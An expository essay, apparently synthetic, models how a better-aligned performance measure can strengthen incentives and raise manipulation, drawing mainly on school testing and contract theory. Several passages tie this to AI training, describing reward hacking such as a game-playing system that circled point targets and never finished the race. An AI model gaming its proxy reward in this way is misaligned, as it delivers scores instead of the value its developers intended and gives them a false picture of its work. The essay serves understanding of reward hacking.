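# Whether a better-aligned proxy reward can increase manipulation and harm the principal

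## Proxy rewards, performance measures and what "better aligned" means

In a principal–agent relationship, one party (the principal) wants something done, and another (the agent) does it and responds to reward. The principal rarely sees everything the agent does and often cannot quantify what she gets from it. So she ties the reward to a performance measure she can observe, such as the number of units that leave the factory. The agent then has a reason to raise the measure, whether or not that achieves what the principal wanted. Economists developed the theory for employees and suppliers. Developers of AI models face a version of the same problem, because they train a model to raise a score that stands in for what they want.

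Replacing a poor performance measure with a better one might lead to more manipulation, and might even leave the principal worse off than if she had kept the old one. A principal who trusts a measure more will usually let more depend on it, which increases what an agent gains by raising it dishonestly.

Suppose a school district pays teachers a bonus for each point their pupils gain on a yearly mathematics test. The district keeps the bonus at 20 dollars a point because the test covers only routine calculation, which leaves out much of mathematics. It then buys a better test, with problems that require reasoning, and raises the bonus to 60 dollars a point. Teachers now have more reason to teach well, but they also have more reason to get last year's test and drill their classes on its questions, because a point gained that way also earns 60 dollars.

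### The contract and its counterpart in AI training

*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons 2001) surveys the field using a simple contract of this kind, w = s + bp. The agent's pay w is a fixed salary s plus a bonus bp that depends on the performance measure p. The incentive strength b is how much pay rises when the measure rises by one unit; in the school district it went from 20 dollars to 60. The principal cares about a different quantity, the value y that the agent's work creates for her, but no enforceable contract can refer to it. In Gibbons's model nobody ever observes y, although the principal eventually receives it.

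Manipulation, m, is action that raises the measure without creating value. Gibbons recounts a case from the H.J. Heinz Company, where division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose on the previous year. They delivered steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and prepaying for services. Manipulation usually has a cost for the agent, if only time and the risk of discovery. A convenient assumption is that this cost equals km²/2, so doubling m quadruples it. The manipulation cost k sets how fast it grows.

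Manipulation wastes the agent's effort, and it can also harm the principal directly. The direct harm, h, is her additional loss from each unit of manipulation. Sears, for example, paid its auto-repair mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. California officials prepared to close Sears's entire auto-repair business in the state, which would have been a far greater loss to Sears than the mechanics' wasted time.

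Surplus, S, is the value created minus the agent's costs and the direct harm. An agent will take a job only if it is at least as attractive as the next best alternative, called the outside option. If the principal can set the salary so that the agent is only just willing to take the job, she keeps the whole surplus. She then also pays for the effort the agent puts into manipulation, because the salary has to compensate the agent for all the effort the job involves.

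In AI training, the performance measure is a proxy reward, a score that developers train a model to increase as a stand-in for what they want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes the designer as the principal, the AI system as the agent, and the reward function as an incomplete contract, one that leaves out circumstances its drafters did not foresee or could not describe. One of its examples is a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system circled targets that gave points and never finished the race.

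Developers settle for proxies because people's true preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains, and because qualities such as truthfulness have no simple algorithmic definition. Theorists often use the term "gold" reward for the ideal that the proxy replaces. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) measures the loss from an imperfect proxy by how much worse a model performs when developers train it on the proxy instead of the gold reward.

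Incentive strength corresponds to optimisation pressure, which is how hard training pushes a model towards a higher proxy reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways its designers did not intend and do not want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that the parallel is imperfect, because a human agent already has interests of their own, whereas an AI system gets its goal from the designer. They argue that a conflict of interest still arises whenever the stated reward differs from the intended one.

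### Four meanings of a better measure

A measure can be better because it responds to the right efforts in the right proportions, contains less noise, is harder to manipulate, or correlates more strongly with value in past data. A measure may improve in one of these ways without improving in the others, and people who announce a "better" test or reward seldom say which they have improved.

The right efforts in the right proportions is the sense that matters for "better aligned". Suppose a teacher divides effort between drill in calculation, a₁, and teaching pupils to reason, a₂, and suppose a unit of reasoning is worth three times a unit of drill, so that y = a₁ + 3a₂. A pure calculation test responds to drill alone: p = a₁. A test that includes reasoning problems might respond to both equally: p = a₁ + a₂. Each pair of weights, (1, 3) for value and (1, 0) or (1, 1) for the tests, defines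 an arrow on a plane. The alignment of the measure, c, is the cosine of the angle between the arrow for value and the arrow for the measure. With weights f₁ and f₂ in value and g₁ and g₂ in the measure,

c = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (√(f₁² + f₂²) × √(g₁² + g₂²)).

Alignment is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is 1/√10, or about 0.32, for the calculation test and 4/√20, or about 0.89, for the mixed test. Marking the test out of 1,000 instead of 100 lengthens the arrow but doesn't change the angle. Gibbons calls this a matter of scaling, and the principal can undo it by changing b.

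Scores also vary with luck, such as a flu outbreak in exam week. This noise is separate from alignment, so a measure can be noisy but perfectly aligned, or precise but badly aligned. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two parameters, distortion and risk. Noise affects incentives because a risk-averse agent wants compensation for pay that varies with luck. Bengt Holmstrom's Nobel lecture slides (Holmstrom, 2018) include a more precise measure among the reasons for a stronger incentive, so a principal may also raise b when noise falls.

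Making a measure less noisy can also make it easier to manipulate. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, shows how this happens in school testing. To compare this year's pupils with last year's, test makers need questions whose difficulty they already know, so they repeat some questions or try them out on other pupils beforehand. In many systems, a fifth or more of the questions on one year's form come from the previous year's. Test makers also screen questions for statistical regularity, which favours familiar formats. These practices make scores more reliable when teachers have no stake in them, but teachers who do have a stake can coach pupils for the repeated questions and familiar formats. Neal would judge teachers on a separate test without repeated questions or predictable formats, and accepts that such a test would probably not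 yield scores on a common scale.

A measure that is harder to manipulate has a higher k. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2018) distinguishes making a metric harder to manipulate from bringing it closer to the goal, and the remedies differ. A combination of several metrics may match the goal better than any one of them. To counter gaming, Manheim suggests keeping the metric secret, randomising it, or choosing it after the agents have acted.

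In schools the two tasks are easy to confuse, because educators use "alignment" for the match between a test and the curriculum, which is close to c, though not identical. A test can cover exactly what it should and still reward coaching. *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) argues that such alignment is not enough to prevent score inflation. In Eduwonkette's *An Interview with Daniel Koretz* (2008), Koretz listed the belief "that alignment is a cure-all" among the most common misconceptions about testing.

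The remaining measure, correlation with value in past data, is easy to compute but can be high even when alignment is low. In the calculation test example, if u is what pupils bring from home, value becomes y = a₁ + 3a₂ + u and the score becomes p = a₁ + u + e, where e is a small marking error. If all teachers taught in the same way before the bonus, a₁ and a₂ did not differ between classes, so all the variation in the past data comes from u and e. If u has a variance of 9 and e, independent of it, a variance of 1, the correlation between score and value is 9/√(9 × 10), or about 0.95. The alignment is still 0.32, and a bonus on this score encourages drill, the less valuable of the two efforts.

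Suppose the district could instead use an inspector's rating, q = a₁ + 3a₂ + v, where v is the inspector's mood and is unrelated to u. In the same data, the rating has zero correlation with value, but its alignment is 1. A district that chose by past correlation would choose the test, even though the rating points teachers in exactly the right direction.

Gibbons, who credits Baker with the point, illustrates it with a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price. The two are correlated because both rise and fall with the economy, as Rasmusen (2007) explains in notes on the published version of the survey. But a manager whose bonus depends on earnings will still focus on the short run at the expense of the long run. Past data come from a time when nobody had a reason to act on the measure. In Manheim's example, students who sit near the front tend to get better grades, but a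 teacher who made seat position part of the grade would learn less from the grades.

### Neglect and manipulation

An incomplete measure encourages people to neglect what it leaves out, which is different from manipulating the measure. A teacher who replaces lessons in reasoning with drill neglects valuable work that the test misses, but the pupils do learn to calculate, and their scores fairly reflect how well. A teacher who has pupils memorise last year's answers is manipulating the measure, because the scores rise while the pupils learn almost nothing.

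Schools show both neglect and manipulation. Brookings' *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools* lists shifts of time towards tested subjects and heavily tested topics, which neglect the rest. It also lists manipulation through coaching for misleadingly high scores, outright cheating and the strategic choice of which students sit the test. Neglect and manipulation are not always easy to tell apart, but a workable way to tell is to ask whether the principal would want any of the activity if the measure did not exist. She would still want students to practise some long division, but not to memorise the answer to a particular exam question.

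Better alignment directly reduces neglect, because teachers have a reason to teach reasoning if the test includes reasoning problems. It does not by itself make last year's paper harder to get. Holmstrom's slides list measures that are misaligned with the objective separately from measures that people can easily manipulate, but not every model separates them. In one of Gibbons's examples, value is y = a₁ and the measure is p = a₁ + a₂, so the second action adds nothing to value but widens the angle between measure and value. A single alignment number then mixes coverage with loopholes, and a rise in it could come from a change in either. The alignment c is more useful if it covers only productive efforts and manipulation enters separately, with its own cost k, because a principal can often improve a measure's coverage without closing its loopholes.

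Writers on AI do not always observe this distinction. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove that when an evaluation covers only some dimensions of quality, an agent with limited resources will under-invest in the others. They call this reward hacking, but the theorem describes neglect and would hold even for an agent that never raised its score dishonestly.

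### Goodhart's law and two separate questions

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Extreme scores may lie outside the range in which the old relationship held. An intervention can break the causal link between the measure and the goal. Finally, other agents with their own goals can manipulate the measure, as the teacher with last year's paper does.

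The law is about what happens to a single measure when it becomes a target. Comparing a good measure with a poor one involves two different questions. The first is whether the amount of manipulation, m, is larger after the principal improves the measure and resets b than it was under the old measure and the old b. This amount can grow even while manipulation's share of the score shrinks. The second is whether the principal ends up worse off, with a lower S than under the old measure. The benchmark is the old measure with all the neglect it caused, since the principal has no ideal measure that nobody can manipulate.

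A new test that increases manipulation can leave the district better or worse off, as some invented figures show. Under the old test, the teaching is worth 100, the teacher's costs are 40 and the direct harm from manipulation is 5, which leaves a surplus of 55. Under the new test, the teaching is worth 130, the costs are 55, and manipulation triples, so the harm is 15. The surplus is 60, and the district gains despite the extra manipulation. If each unit of manipulation did twice as much harm, the surplus would be 50 under the old test and 45 under the new one, so the district should have kept the old test.

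Which case is closer to the truth depends on how far the principal raises b and on what she gains from the stronger incentive. A naive principal sets b as if nobody could manipulate the measure. A more careful principal allows for manipulation, but that may not help her much unless she can commit in advance to how she will use the measure.

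## Why a better-aligned measure leads to stronger incentives and more manipulation

A better-aligned measure can lead to more manipulation even when the principal is not naive. Suppose she knows exactly how the agent will manipulate and commits to the incentive strength b that maximizes surplus. If the measure's alignment improves, she will choose a higher b, and the agent will manipulate more. A short linear model shows why.

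### What the agent chooses

The agent divides effort among several productive tasks. The vector e lists these efforts, and f lists how much a unit of each adds to value, so value is f·e, the sum of each effort times its weight. The measure is g·e + m, where g lists the measure's weights on productive efforts and m is manipulation, which raises the measure one for one. Both f and g have length one, so f·g equals the alignment c. In the school example, f is about (0.32, 0.95), and g for the mixed test is about (0.71, 0.71).

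Productive effort costs the agent |e|²/2, half the sum of the squared efforts, and manipulation costs km²/2. Pay is a salary s plus b times the measure, so the agent picks e and m to make

s + b(g·e + m) − |e|²/2 − km²/2

as large as possible. Another unit of manipulation earns b and costs km, so the agent stops where the two are equal, at m = b/k. Another unit of effort on a task earns b times that task's weight in g, and it costs an amount equal to the effort already going into the task. The same reasoning therefore gives e = bg.

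Neither formula contains c, so the agent responds only to the measure and the money, regardless of what the work is worth to the principal. If the school district bought the better test but left the bonus at 20 dollars a point, teachers would shift their lessons towards reasoning, but they would have the same incentive as before to get last year's paper. At a fixed b, better alignment does not change the amount of manipulation.

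The principal also can't use b to change the mix of work and manipulation. Productive effort has length b and manipulation is b/k, so the ratio of manipulation to work is 1/k whatever the bonus. Göx and Michaeli (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion, Incentive Contracting, and Performance Manipulation*, find the same thing in a model where a manager is paid on reported earnings and can raise them through real work or through manipulation, which accountants call window dressing. A higher bonus rate increases both, and the ratio between them depends only on how readily each changes reported earnings.

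### What the principal chooses

An effort of bg creates value of f·(bg) = bc. The agent's costs are b²/2 for the effort and k(b/k)²/2, or b²/(2k), for the manipulation. The manipulation also does direct harm of hb/k. Surplus is therefore

S = bc − b²(1 + 1/k)/2 − hb/k.

The salary cancels out of S. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that in linear contracts generally, the fixed part of pay only divides the surplus between the two parties. A principal who can set the salary freely will therefore choose whatever b maximizes S.

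Each small increase in b adds value at the rate c and direct harm at the rate h/k, no matter how high b already is. It also adds to the agent's costs at the rate b(1 + 1/k), which grows as b grows. The principal should stop where the gain and the cost are equal:

b* = (c − h/k)/(1 + 1/k).

The agent then manipulates by

m* = b*/k = (c − h/k)/(k + 1).

Incentive strength and manipulation both rise with alignment, c. Under a poorly aligned measure, the principal pays for a lot of effort that does little for her. One unit of effort in the direction of the measure creates 0.6 units of value when c is 0.6 and 0.9 units when c is 0.9, but the agent's cost of effort is the same in both cases. Because the principal gets more value from the same effort when alignment is higher, she sets stronger incentives, and each increase in incentive strength brings a little more manipulation. Each increase of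 0.1 in c adds 0.1/(k + 1) to manipulation.

The formulas hold only when c is greater than h/k. Below that, even a tiny bonus does more harm through manipulation than good through effort, so the principal does best to pay a fixed salary. A negative b would reward low scores, which an agent can usually produce without doing any work. When a measure improves from just below this threshold to just above it, the principal starts paying a bonus based on it, and manipulation rises from zero.

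In this example, k = 2 and h = 0.4, so the threshold is 0.2, and alignment rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The middle row of the table shows the result if the principal changes the measure but not b.

| Alignment and incentive strength | Value | Manipulation | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.6, b = 0.27 (the best b for this measure) | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| c = 0.9, b still 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
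| c = 0.9, b = 0.47 (the best b for this measure) | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

For scale, a principal who could pay for value directly, with no manipulation, would get a surplus of 0.5.

Surplus rises by 0.11, of which 0.08 comes from the change of measure alone. The stronger bonus adds the other 0.03 and causes all of the additional manipulation. It must raise surplus on net if the principal has chosen b to maximise surplus and has the right figures for k and h. But a principal who suspected that she had underestimated the direct harm could leave b unchanged and still keep most of the benefit of the new measure.

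Alignment rose by half in this example, while b and manipulation both rose by three quarters. The difference comes from direct harm, which takes a fixed 0.2 off the alignment before the bonus earns the principal anything, leaving 0.4 under the old measure and 0.7 under the new one. Without direct harm, b would rise only in proportion to c.

Whether manipulation has become worse also depends on how one counts it. The total has risen from 0.13 to 0.23, but the amount per unit of value the agent creates has fallen from 0.83 to 0.56. Manipulation makes up one third of the score under both measures, because the agent always mixes work and manipulation in the same ratio. An auditor who checked what fraction of a typical score was genuine would therefore notice no change, even though teachers were cheating more.

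### Less noise also means more manipulation

If the measure contains a random error with variance σ², the bonus part of pay has a variance of b²σ². On Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumptions about the agent's preferences and the shape of the error, the compensation that a risk-averse agent wants for this comes to rb²σ²/2, where r is the strength of the agent's aversion to risk. The principal pays it through the salary, so it reduces the surplus, and the best incentive strength becomes

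b* = (c − h/k)/(1 + 1/k + rσ²).

The agent still chooses m = b/k, since luck does not change what another unit of manipulation earns. Less noise therefore raises both b* and manipulation. If c is 0.9, rσ² is 1, and k and h are as before, b* is 0.28 and manipulation is 0.14. If the district halves the typical size of the error, perhaps by testing pupils on several days, the variance falls to a quarter and rσ² to 0.25. This raises b* to 0.40 and manipulation to 0.20. The test covers the same material and is as easy to cheat on as before, but more money now depends on it. The repeated questions and familiar formats that Neal described would increase manipulation further, because they lower k as well as the noise.

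In the formula for b*, 1/k and rσ² appear together because they have the same effect on the contract. Each represents a cost that grows with the square of b and produces nothing for the principal. Holmstrom and Milgrom note in a footnote that an agent's ability to manipulate could replace measurement error in their model, and that with a suitable cost of manipulation the best incentives would be the same. So it is hard to tell from a weak bonus alone whether the principal is worried about luck, worried about manipulation, or using a measure that points in the wrong direction.

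### Where the model comes from

Much of the earlier theory dealt with neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many employment contracts pay a fixed wage even where the employer has good, objective measures of output and workers would respond to a bonus. They argued that incentives direct workers' attention as well as motivate hard work. In their model, effort on one task can make effort on another harder, as when both must fit into the same working day.

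One of their examples is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which no test can. The teacher does some of each even without a bonus. Leaving risk aside, the best bonus on the test is B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂), where B₁ is the value of another unit of basic-skills teaching and B₂ is the value of another unit of higher-order teaching. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's cost function, is how much higher-order teaching the teacher drops for each additional unit of basic-skills teaching. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 3 and the fraction is 0.2, the best bonus is 1 − 3 × 0.2, or 0.4. If the fraction is a third or more, there should be no bonus.

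They also prove a more extreme result about a homeowner who hires a building contractor. She cares about speed, which she can measure, and about qualities such as courtesy and attention to detail, which she can't. Suppose the job is worthless to her without any of the unmeasured qualities, and the contractor can shift attention freely between them and speed. Then the best contract pays a fixed price, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, because any bonus for speed would draw all the contractor's attention away from the unmeasured qualities.

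Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why commercial construction contracts often include a bonus for finishing on time or a penalty for finishing late, while home remodelling contracts seldom do, even though delays in remodelling are common and very disruptive. They argue that commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and check its quality, and can then safely reward speed. This example of the first half of the mechanism, in which better measurement leads to stronger incentives, is plausible but only an illustration. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void a clause on timing anyway.

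In the simple model with c and k, working more on one task doesn't make another harder, so a bonus for drill does not take time away from reasoning. This simplification probably understates the rise in incentives. When tasks compete for the same hours, the best bonus on a narrow measure may be zero, while a measure that covers all the important tasks can justify a substantial one. Switching to the broader measure then raises both b and manipulation by more than in the simple model.

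Holmstrom and Milgrom's formal results concern where agents direct their effort, but they illustrate a possible effect of testing with a case of manipulation. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave geography classes the answers to questions on the state's test of basic skills to improve the teacher's own performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their general framework can accommodate activities the principal does not want, such as manipulating accounting figures, but they don't work out that case.

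In an earlier model by Baker, which Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss, the agent learns something about the circumstances before deciding how hard to work. The measure responds more strongly to work in some circumstances than in others, and these are not always the ones in which work is most valuable. A salesperson on commission, for example, might put the most effort into large orders with thin margins. Because the agent works hardest at the wrong times, the employer does best to weaken the incentive, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. Theorists had usually explained weak incentives by the agent's dislike of risk, and Baker added a second reason, the mismatch between the measure and the objective. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that his model is mathematically equivalent to one with several tasks, since working in different circumstances can count as doing different tasks.

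Feltham and Xie (1994) measured the mismatch by comparing each task's weight in value with its weight in the measure. Their index of misallocation for two tasks is (f₁g₂ − f₂g₁)², which is zero for a perfectly aligned measure. Schnedler (2003), in *On the Prudence of Rewarding A While Hoping For B*, criticizes this index because it changes when the principal merely rescales the score. In the school example, with weights of 1 and 3 in value, the index is 9 for the calculation test and 4 for the mixed one. If the district awarded ten times as many marks for everything in the mixed test, the index would rise to 400, even though teachers would behave the same way if the district also divided the bonus per mark by ten.

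The angle that Baker proposed in 2002 does not have this problem, because scaling a vector doesn't change its direction. It also separates alignment from noise. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that surplus in the Feltham and Xie model with one measure is the product of the ideal surplus, the square of the alignment c, and a noise factor that equals 1/(1 + rσ²) when g has length one. A measure with an alignment of 0.6 therefore gives the principal only 36 per cent of the ideal surplus, before any losses from noise and manipulation.

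The link from alignment to incentive strength is therefore well established in the theory. In *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) write the best bonus in Baker's framework as f·g/(|g|² + rσ²) and note that a better-aligned measure raises both the bonus and the total surplus. The formula for b* with manipulation is a special case of theirs, in which manipulation is one more task, measured in units that cost the agent as much as a unit of ordinary effort. Manipulation then has a weight of 1/√k in the measure and −h/√k in value, so f·g becomes c − h/k and |g|² becomes 1 + 1/k. Substituting these into their formula gives b*.

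Göx and Michaeli's model is the closest published one in its treatment of manipulation. It includes window dressing and direct harm but only one productive task, so alignment as measured by c is always perfect. Their best bonus rate equals b* with c = 1. Direct harm in their model is the share of each inflated dollar of earnings that the firm later loses in cash, so h = 0.4 would mean a loss of 40 cents. The simple model combines their treatment of manipulation with Baker's angle. It departs from usual practice only by keeping manipulation out of the angle, so that closing a loophole does not count as better alignment.

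### Assumptions that matter

The model holds the length of g at one, and this is less innocent than it looks. A mere change of scale is harmless, because it inflates the return to teaching and to cheating alike. But a new test might respond much more strongly to good teaching while a stolen paper adds no more to the score than it used to. If G is the length of g, with the effect of manipulation still one for one, the best incentive strength is

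b* = (Gc − h/k)/(G² + 1/k).

Suppose alignment rises from 0.6 to 0.9, as before, but G also rises from 1 to 3. Then b* is 0.26 and manipulation is 0.13, almost the same as under the old measure. The new measure is so sensitive to effort that a modest bonus induces a lot of it. Kaarbøe and Olsen find the same pattern with noise in place of manipulation. As the measure becomes more sensitive, the best bonus first rises and then falls.

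A small gain in sensitivity isn't enough to reverse the result. In the school example, the mixed test is more sensitive than the calculation test because it also responds to reasoning and responds just as much to drill, so G rises from 1 to about 1.41. With f still of length one, k = 2 and h = 0.4, b* rises from 0.08 to 0.43, and manipulation rises from 0.04 to 0.21.

The model also assumes that every task is equally burdensome for the agent. Schnedler shows that when some tasks are more burdensome than others and the agent is risk-averse, a perfectly aligned measure is no longer the best one, even among measures with the same ratio of signal to noise. The best measure puts extra weight on the easier tasks. Risk keeps the bonus low, so the agent does less than would be ideal, and the principal gains by shifting some effort from the harder tasks to the easier ones. If two tasks are equally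 valuable and one is twice as burdensome, Schnedler's formula can give the harder task only two thirds of the weight of the other. Since 1/k enters the calculation in the same way as rσ², a risk-neutral agent who can manipulate the measure creates the same exception.

Budde gets around this by redefining the tasks so that each has a separate and equal cost, and restating the noise to match. The cosine then ranks measures correctly again. The principal cares whether the efforts that result from a measure resemble the ideal ones, and the measure's weights are only a guide to that, so somebody who compares two tests by their content alone could get the ranking wrong. If reasoning lessons take far more preparation than drill, the test whose content looks better aligned might not justify a larger bonus.

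Another assumption is that the agent can always raise the measure without creating value. Firms often try to improve alignment by combining several measures, as in the balanced scorecard, a management tool that puts customer and staff indicators beside the financial ones. According to Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, such a combination is perfectly aligned if no action changes one of the measures while leaving the principal's objective and all the other measures untouched. Under a well-designed contract, a manager could then not increase the bonus without also affecting the firm's objective, so a stronger incentive would have no such manipulation to make worse. But the condition is demanding, because a single action can violate it. For example, memorising last year's answers raises one test score and changes nothing else that a school district records.

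Finally, the formal bonus is the only incentive in the model. Kaarbøe and Olsen observe that teachers may have reason to teach to a test even without a bonus, because good scores suggest talent and can lead to a better salary or better classes later. They extend Baker's framework to two periods and add both these career incentives and the ratchet effect, in which good results today lead to a higher standard tomorrow. Better alignment strengthens the ratchet effect, which tends to weaken the bonus. But they show that in their main model this never outweighs the direct effect of better alignment, so the best bonus still rises.

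The result changes when people can also observe a signal of quality that can't be written into a contract. Suppose a teacher's promotion depends partly on what the head thinks of their lessons. If the head's impression and the test both reflect good teaching, the hope of promotion already encourages the right work, so the district can make the test bonus much smaller. If the head is impressed by things that do little for pupils, such as elaborate wall displays, the district has to keep the bonus high to draw the teacher's attention away from them. Kaarbøe and Olsen show that in this setting the best bonus can rise as the measures become more distorted. A district that improved its test might then have good reason to pay less for each point.

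## When the principal gains anyway, and when she loses

A principal who resets incentive strength optimally cannot lose from a better-aligned measure, even though manipulation rises. Suppose the school district adopts the better test and leaves the bonus at 20 dollars a point. Teachers work and cheat exactly as much as before, so the burden on them and the direct harm from cheating stay the same. But their work now goes into more useful teaching, so the district is better off. A different bonus may be better still, but the district can always keep the old one, so its best choice does at least as well.

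The formula for surplus, S = bc − b²(1 + 1/k)/2 − hb/k, leads to the same conclusion. Alignment, c, appears only in the term bc, so raising it by 0.1 at a fixed b adds 0.1b to surplus. At the best incentive strength, surplus equals (c − h/k)²/(2(1 + 1/k)), which also rises with c wherever a bonus is worth paying.

The argument holds even if the principal can't set the salary, for example because a union agreement fixes it. She pays out b times the agent's score, and that score, b(1 + 1/k), does not depend on c. If b is unchanged, her wage bill stays the same and she keeps all the additional value. The argument ignores the price of the new measure, which could exceed the gain.

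### What the argument takes for granted

The principal must be able to commit to keeping the old b, which she can't do if the weight on a measure automatically follows the trust placed in it. She must also control b. A state legislature might set the bonus by a formula she can't change, or parents might start to choose schools by a test they have come to trust. In the second case, the scores matter more to teachers even if the district never changes the bonus.

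She also needs to know k and h, but only if she wants to change b. If she leaves b alone, she can gain without knowing how easy the new measure is to manipulate or how much harm manipulation does, as long as the new measure is no easier to manipulate than the old one.

That proviso is part of the last assumption, that the new measure differs from the old one only in its alignment. In the earlier example, with k = 2 and h = 0.4, a rise in alignment from 0.6 to 0.9 raised the best surplus from 0.05 to 0.16. If the new test also halves the manipulation cost, to k = 1, the best surplus is 0.06 and the district still gains slightly. If k falls to 0.8, the best surplus is 0.04, so no bonus under the new test can match the 0.05 available under the old one.

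When performance measures are noisy, the principal can also do better with a misaligned one. Budde gives an example with two tasks, only one of which is valuable to the principal, where work on either makes the other easier. One measure counts only the valuable task and is perfectly aligned. The other counts both equally and has an alignment of 0.71. Both have the same signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the squared length of the measure's weights divided by the variance of its error. If the agent is risk-averse enough, the misaligned measure is better for the principal. Because each task makes the other easier, the agent does some of both under either measure, and counting both gives a clearer reading of the work. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 4, the surplus is 0.050 under the misaligned measure and 0.048 under the aligned one.

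Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, proves that such a reversal is impossible only if all tasks are equally difficult and none affects the difficulty of another. Few real jobs meet that condition. But the loss in Budde's example is under 5 per cent and does not come from manipulation.

### The condition for harm

Suppose now that b responds to alignment by some rule b(c), which need not be a sensible one. A small improvement in the measure then has two effects on surplus. It adds b directly, for each unit of alignment. It also changes incentive strength at the rate b′(c), and each additional unit of incentive strength adds c to value but costs b(1 + 1/k) + h/k in effort, manipulation and direct harm. The principal is worse off when

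b′(c) × [b(1 + 1/k) + h/k − c] > b.

The expression in square brackets is positive only if b is above its best level, b*. So the principal loses only if incentives are already too strong and rise fast enough for the additional waste to outweigh the direct gain. If her incentives are too weak, she benefits from the better measure and again from a small rise in b, even if she raises it for a bad reason.

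Many rules of thumb keep b in proportion to c, so a measure that is 50% better gets a 50% larger bonus. Harm then requires the last unit of incentive strength to cost more than twice what it brings in. Under any proportional rule, a small improvement in alignment can hurt the principal only if her surplus is already negative. A fixed salary with no bonus gives a surplus of zero in this model, so such a principal was losing money on her bonus scheme before the measure improved.

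### The naive principal

Without manipulation, surplus would be bc − b²/2, so a naive principal, who ignores manipulation, chooses b = c. What she actually gets is

S = c²(1 − 1/k)/2 − hc/k,

and a small improvement in the measure hurts her exactly when c(k − 1) < h.

The table shows how the principal's outcome changes as alignment rises from 0.6 to 0.9 with no direct harm (h = 0). The figures are rounded.

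| Manipulation cost and alignment | Value | Cost of productive effort | Cost of manipulation | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5, c = 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.36 | −0.18 |
| k = 0.5, c = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.81 | −0.41 |
| k = 4, c = 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| k = 4, c = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Manipulation rises by half in both cases, but the principal loses heavily when manipulation is easy (a rise from 1.2 to 1.8) and gains when it is hard (a rise from 0.15 to 0.23).

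When k is 0.5, the agent puts in two units of manipulation for every unit of work, and the effort spent on manipulation costs as much as the work is worth. The principal bears that cost through the salary. When k is 4, naivety hardly matters. Without direct harm, a naive principal gets 1 − 1/k² of the surplus a well-informed one would get, which is 94 per cent at k = 4 and 75 per cent at k = 2.

With direct harm, the principal can lose even when manipulation is fairly costly. Moving from 0.6 to 0.9 leaves the naive principal worse off if h exceeds 0.75 at k = 2, or 2.25 at k = 4. Sears may well have been in this position, given how much it nearly lost through its mechanics' conduct.

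A principal who accounts for the cost of manipulation but overlooks the direct harm is much safer. She sets b = c/(1 + 1/k), and a small improvement in the measure hurts her only when c is below h/k, where the best bonus is zero.

These calculations overstate the naive principal's payoff. They assume that the salary holds the agent to the outside option, but a principal who doesn't expect manipulation will not realise how much the agent earns from it, and will set the salary too high. If she bases the salary on the same mistaken belief as the bonus, the agent gets an additional b²/(2k). With k = 1.5 and h = 0, as alignment rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the pair's joint surplus, as defined here, rises from 0.06 to 0.14, but the agent's windfall rises from 0.12 to 0.27, so the principal's own payoff falls from −0.06 to −0.14. Without direct harm, she then loses whenever the manipulation cost is below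 2, instead of below 1. The windfall might not last, because she could cut the salary once she noticed how many people wanted the job.

### How plausible is such an over-response?

A purely naive principal loses only in rather extreme cases. Without direct harm, and with the salary at the right level, k must be below 1, which means that more than half of every score comes from manipulation. She must also keep paying a bonus that is worse than no bonus.

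The obvious reply is that a principal who observes results will learn to weaken incentives. She has good reason to because, as Gibbons points out, both parties to a contract with an inefficient slope could gain by switching to the efficient one and dividing the gain through the salary. She also has evidence of her mistake. A naive principal expects a score of b and sees b(1 + 1/k), which is three times her forecast when k is 0.5 but only a quarter above it when k is 4, so the evidence is strongest where the mistake does the most harm.

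She may not read it correctly, since scores far above forecast look like success. If there is no direct harm, she also receives exactly the value she expected. Only the wage bill is too high, and a district might readily attribute that to excellent teaching.

There is some evidence that public agencies do learn. Courty and Marschke (2003) describe a US government job-training programme in which a federal agency set performance measures for the agencies below it. Local managers learned to game the measures, and the federal agency found out and revised them, which could lead to new gaming. In *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems*, Marschke and Courty model a designer who cannot know in advance what behaviour a measure will encourage, but discovers it over time and updates the incentive system.

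This only partly supports the reply, because the federal agency responded by changing its measures rather than by weakening the incentives attached to them. A principal who replaces a measure whenever she catches people gaming it also loses much of what she has learned about k and h. If each replacement is better aligned, she has the most reason to raise b when she knows least about how people will manipulate the new measure.

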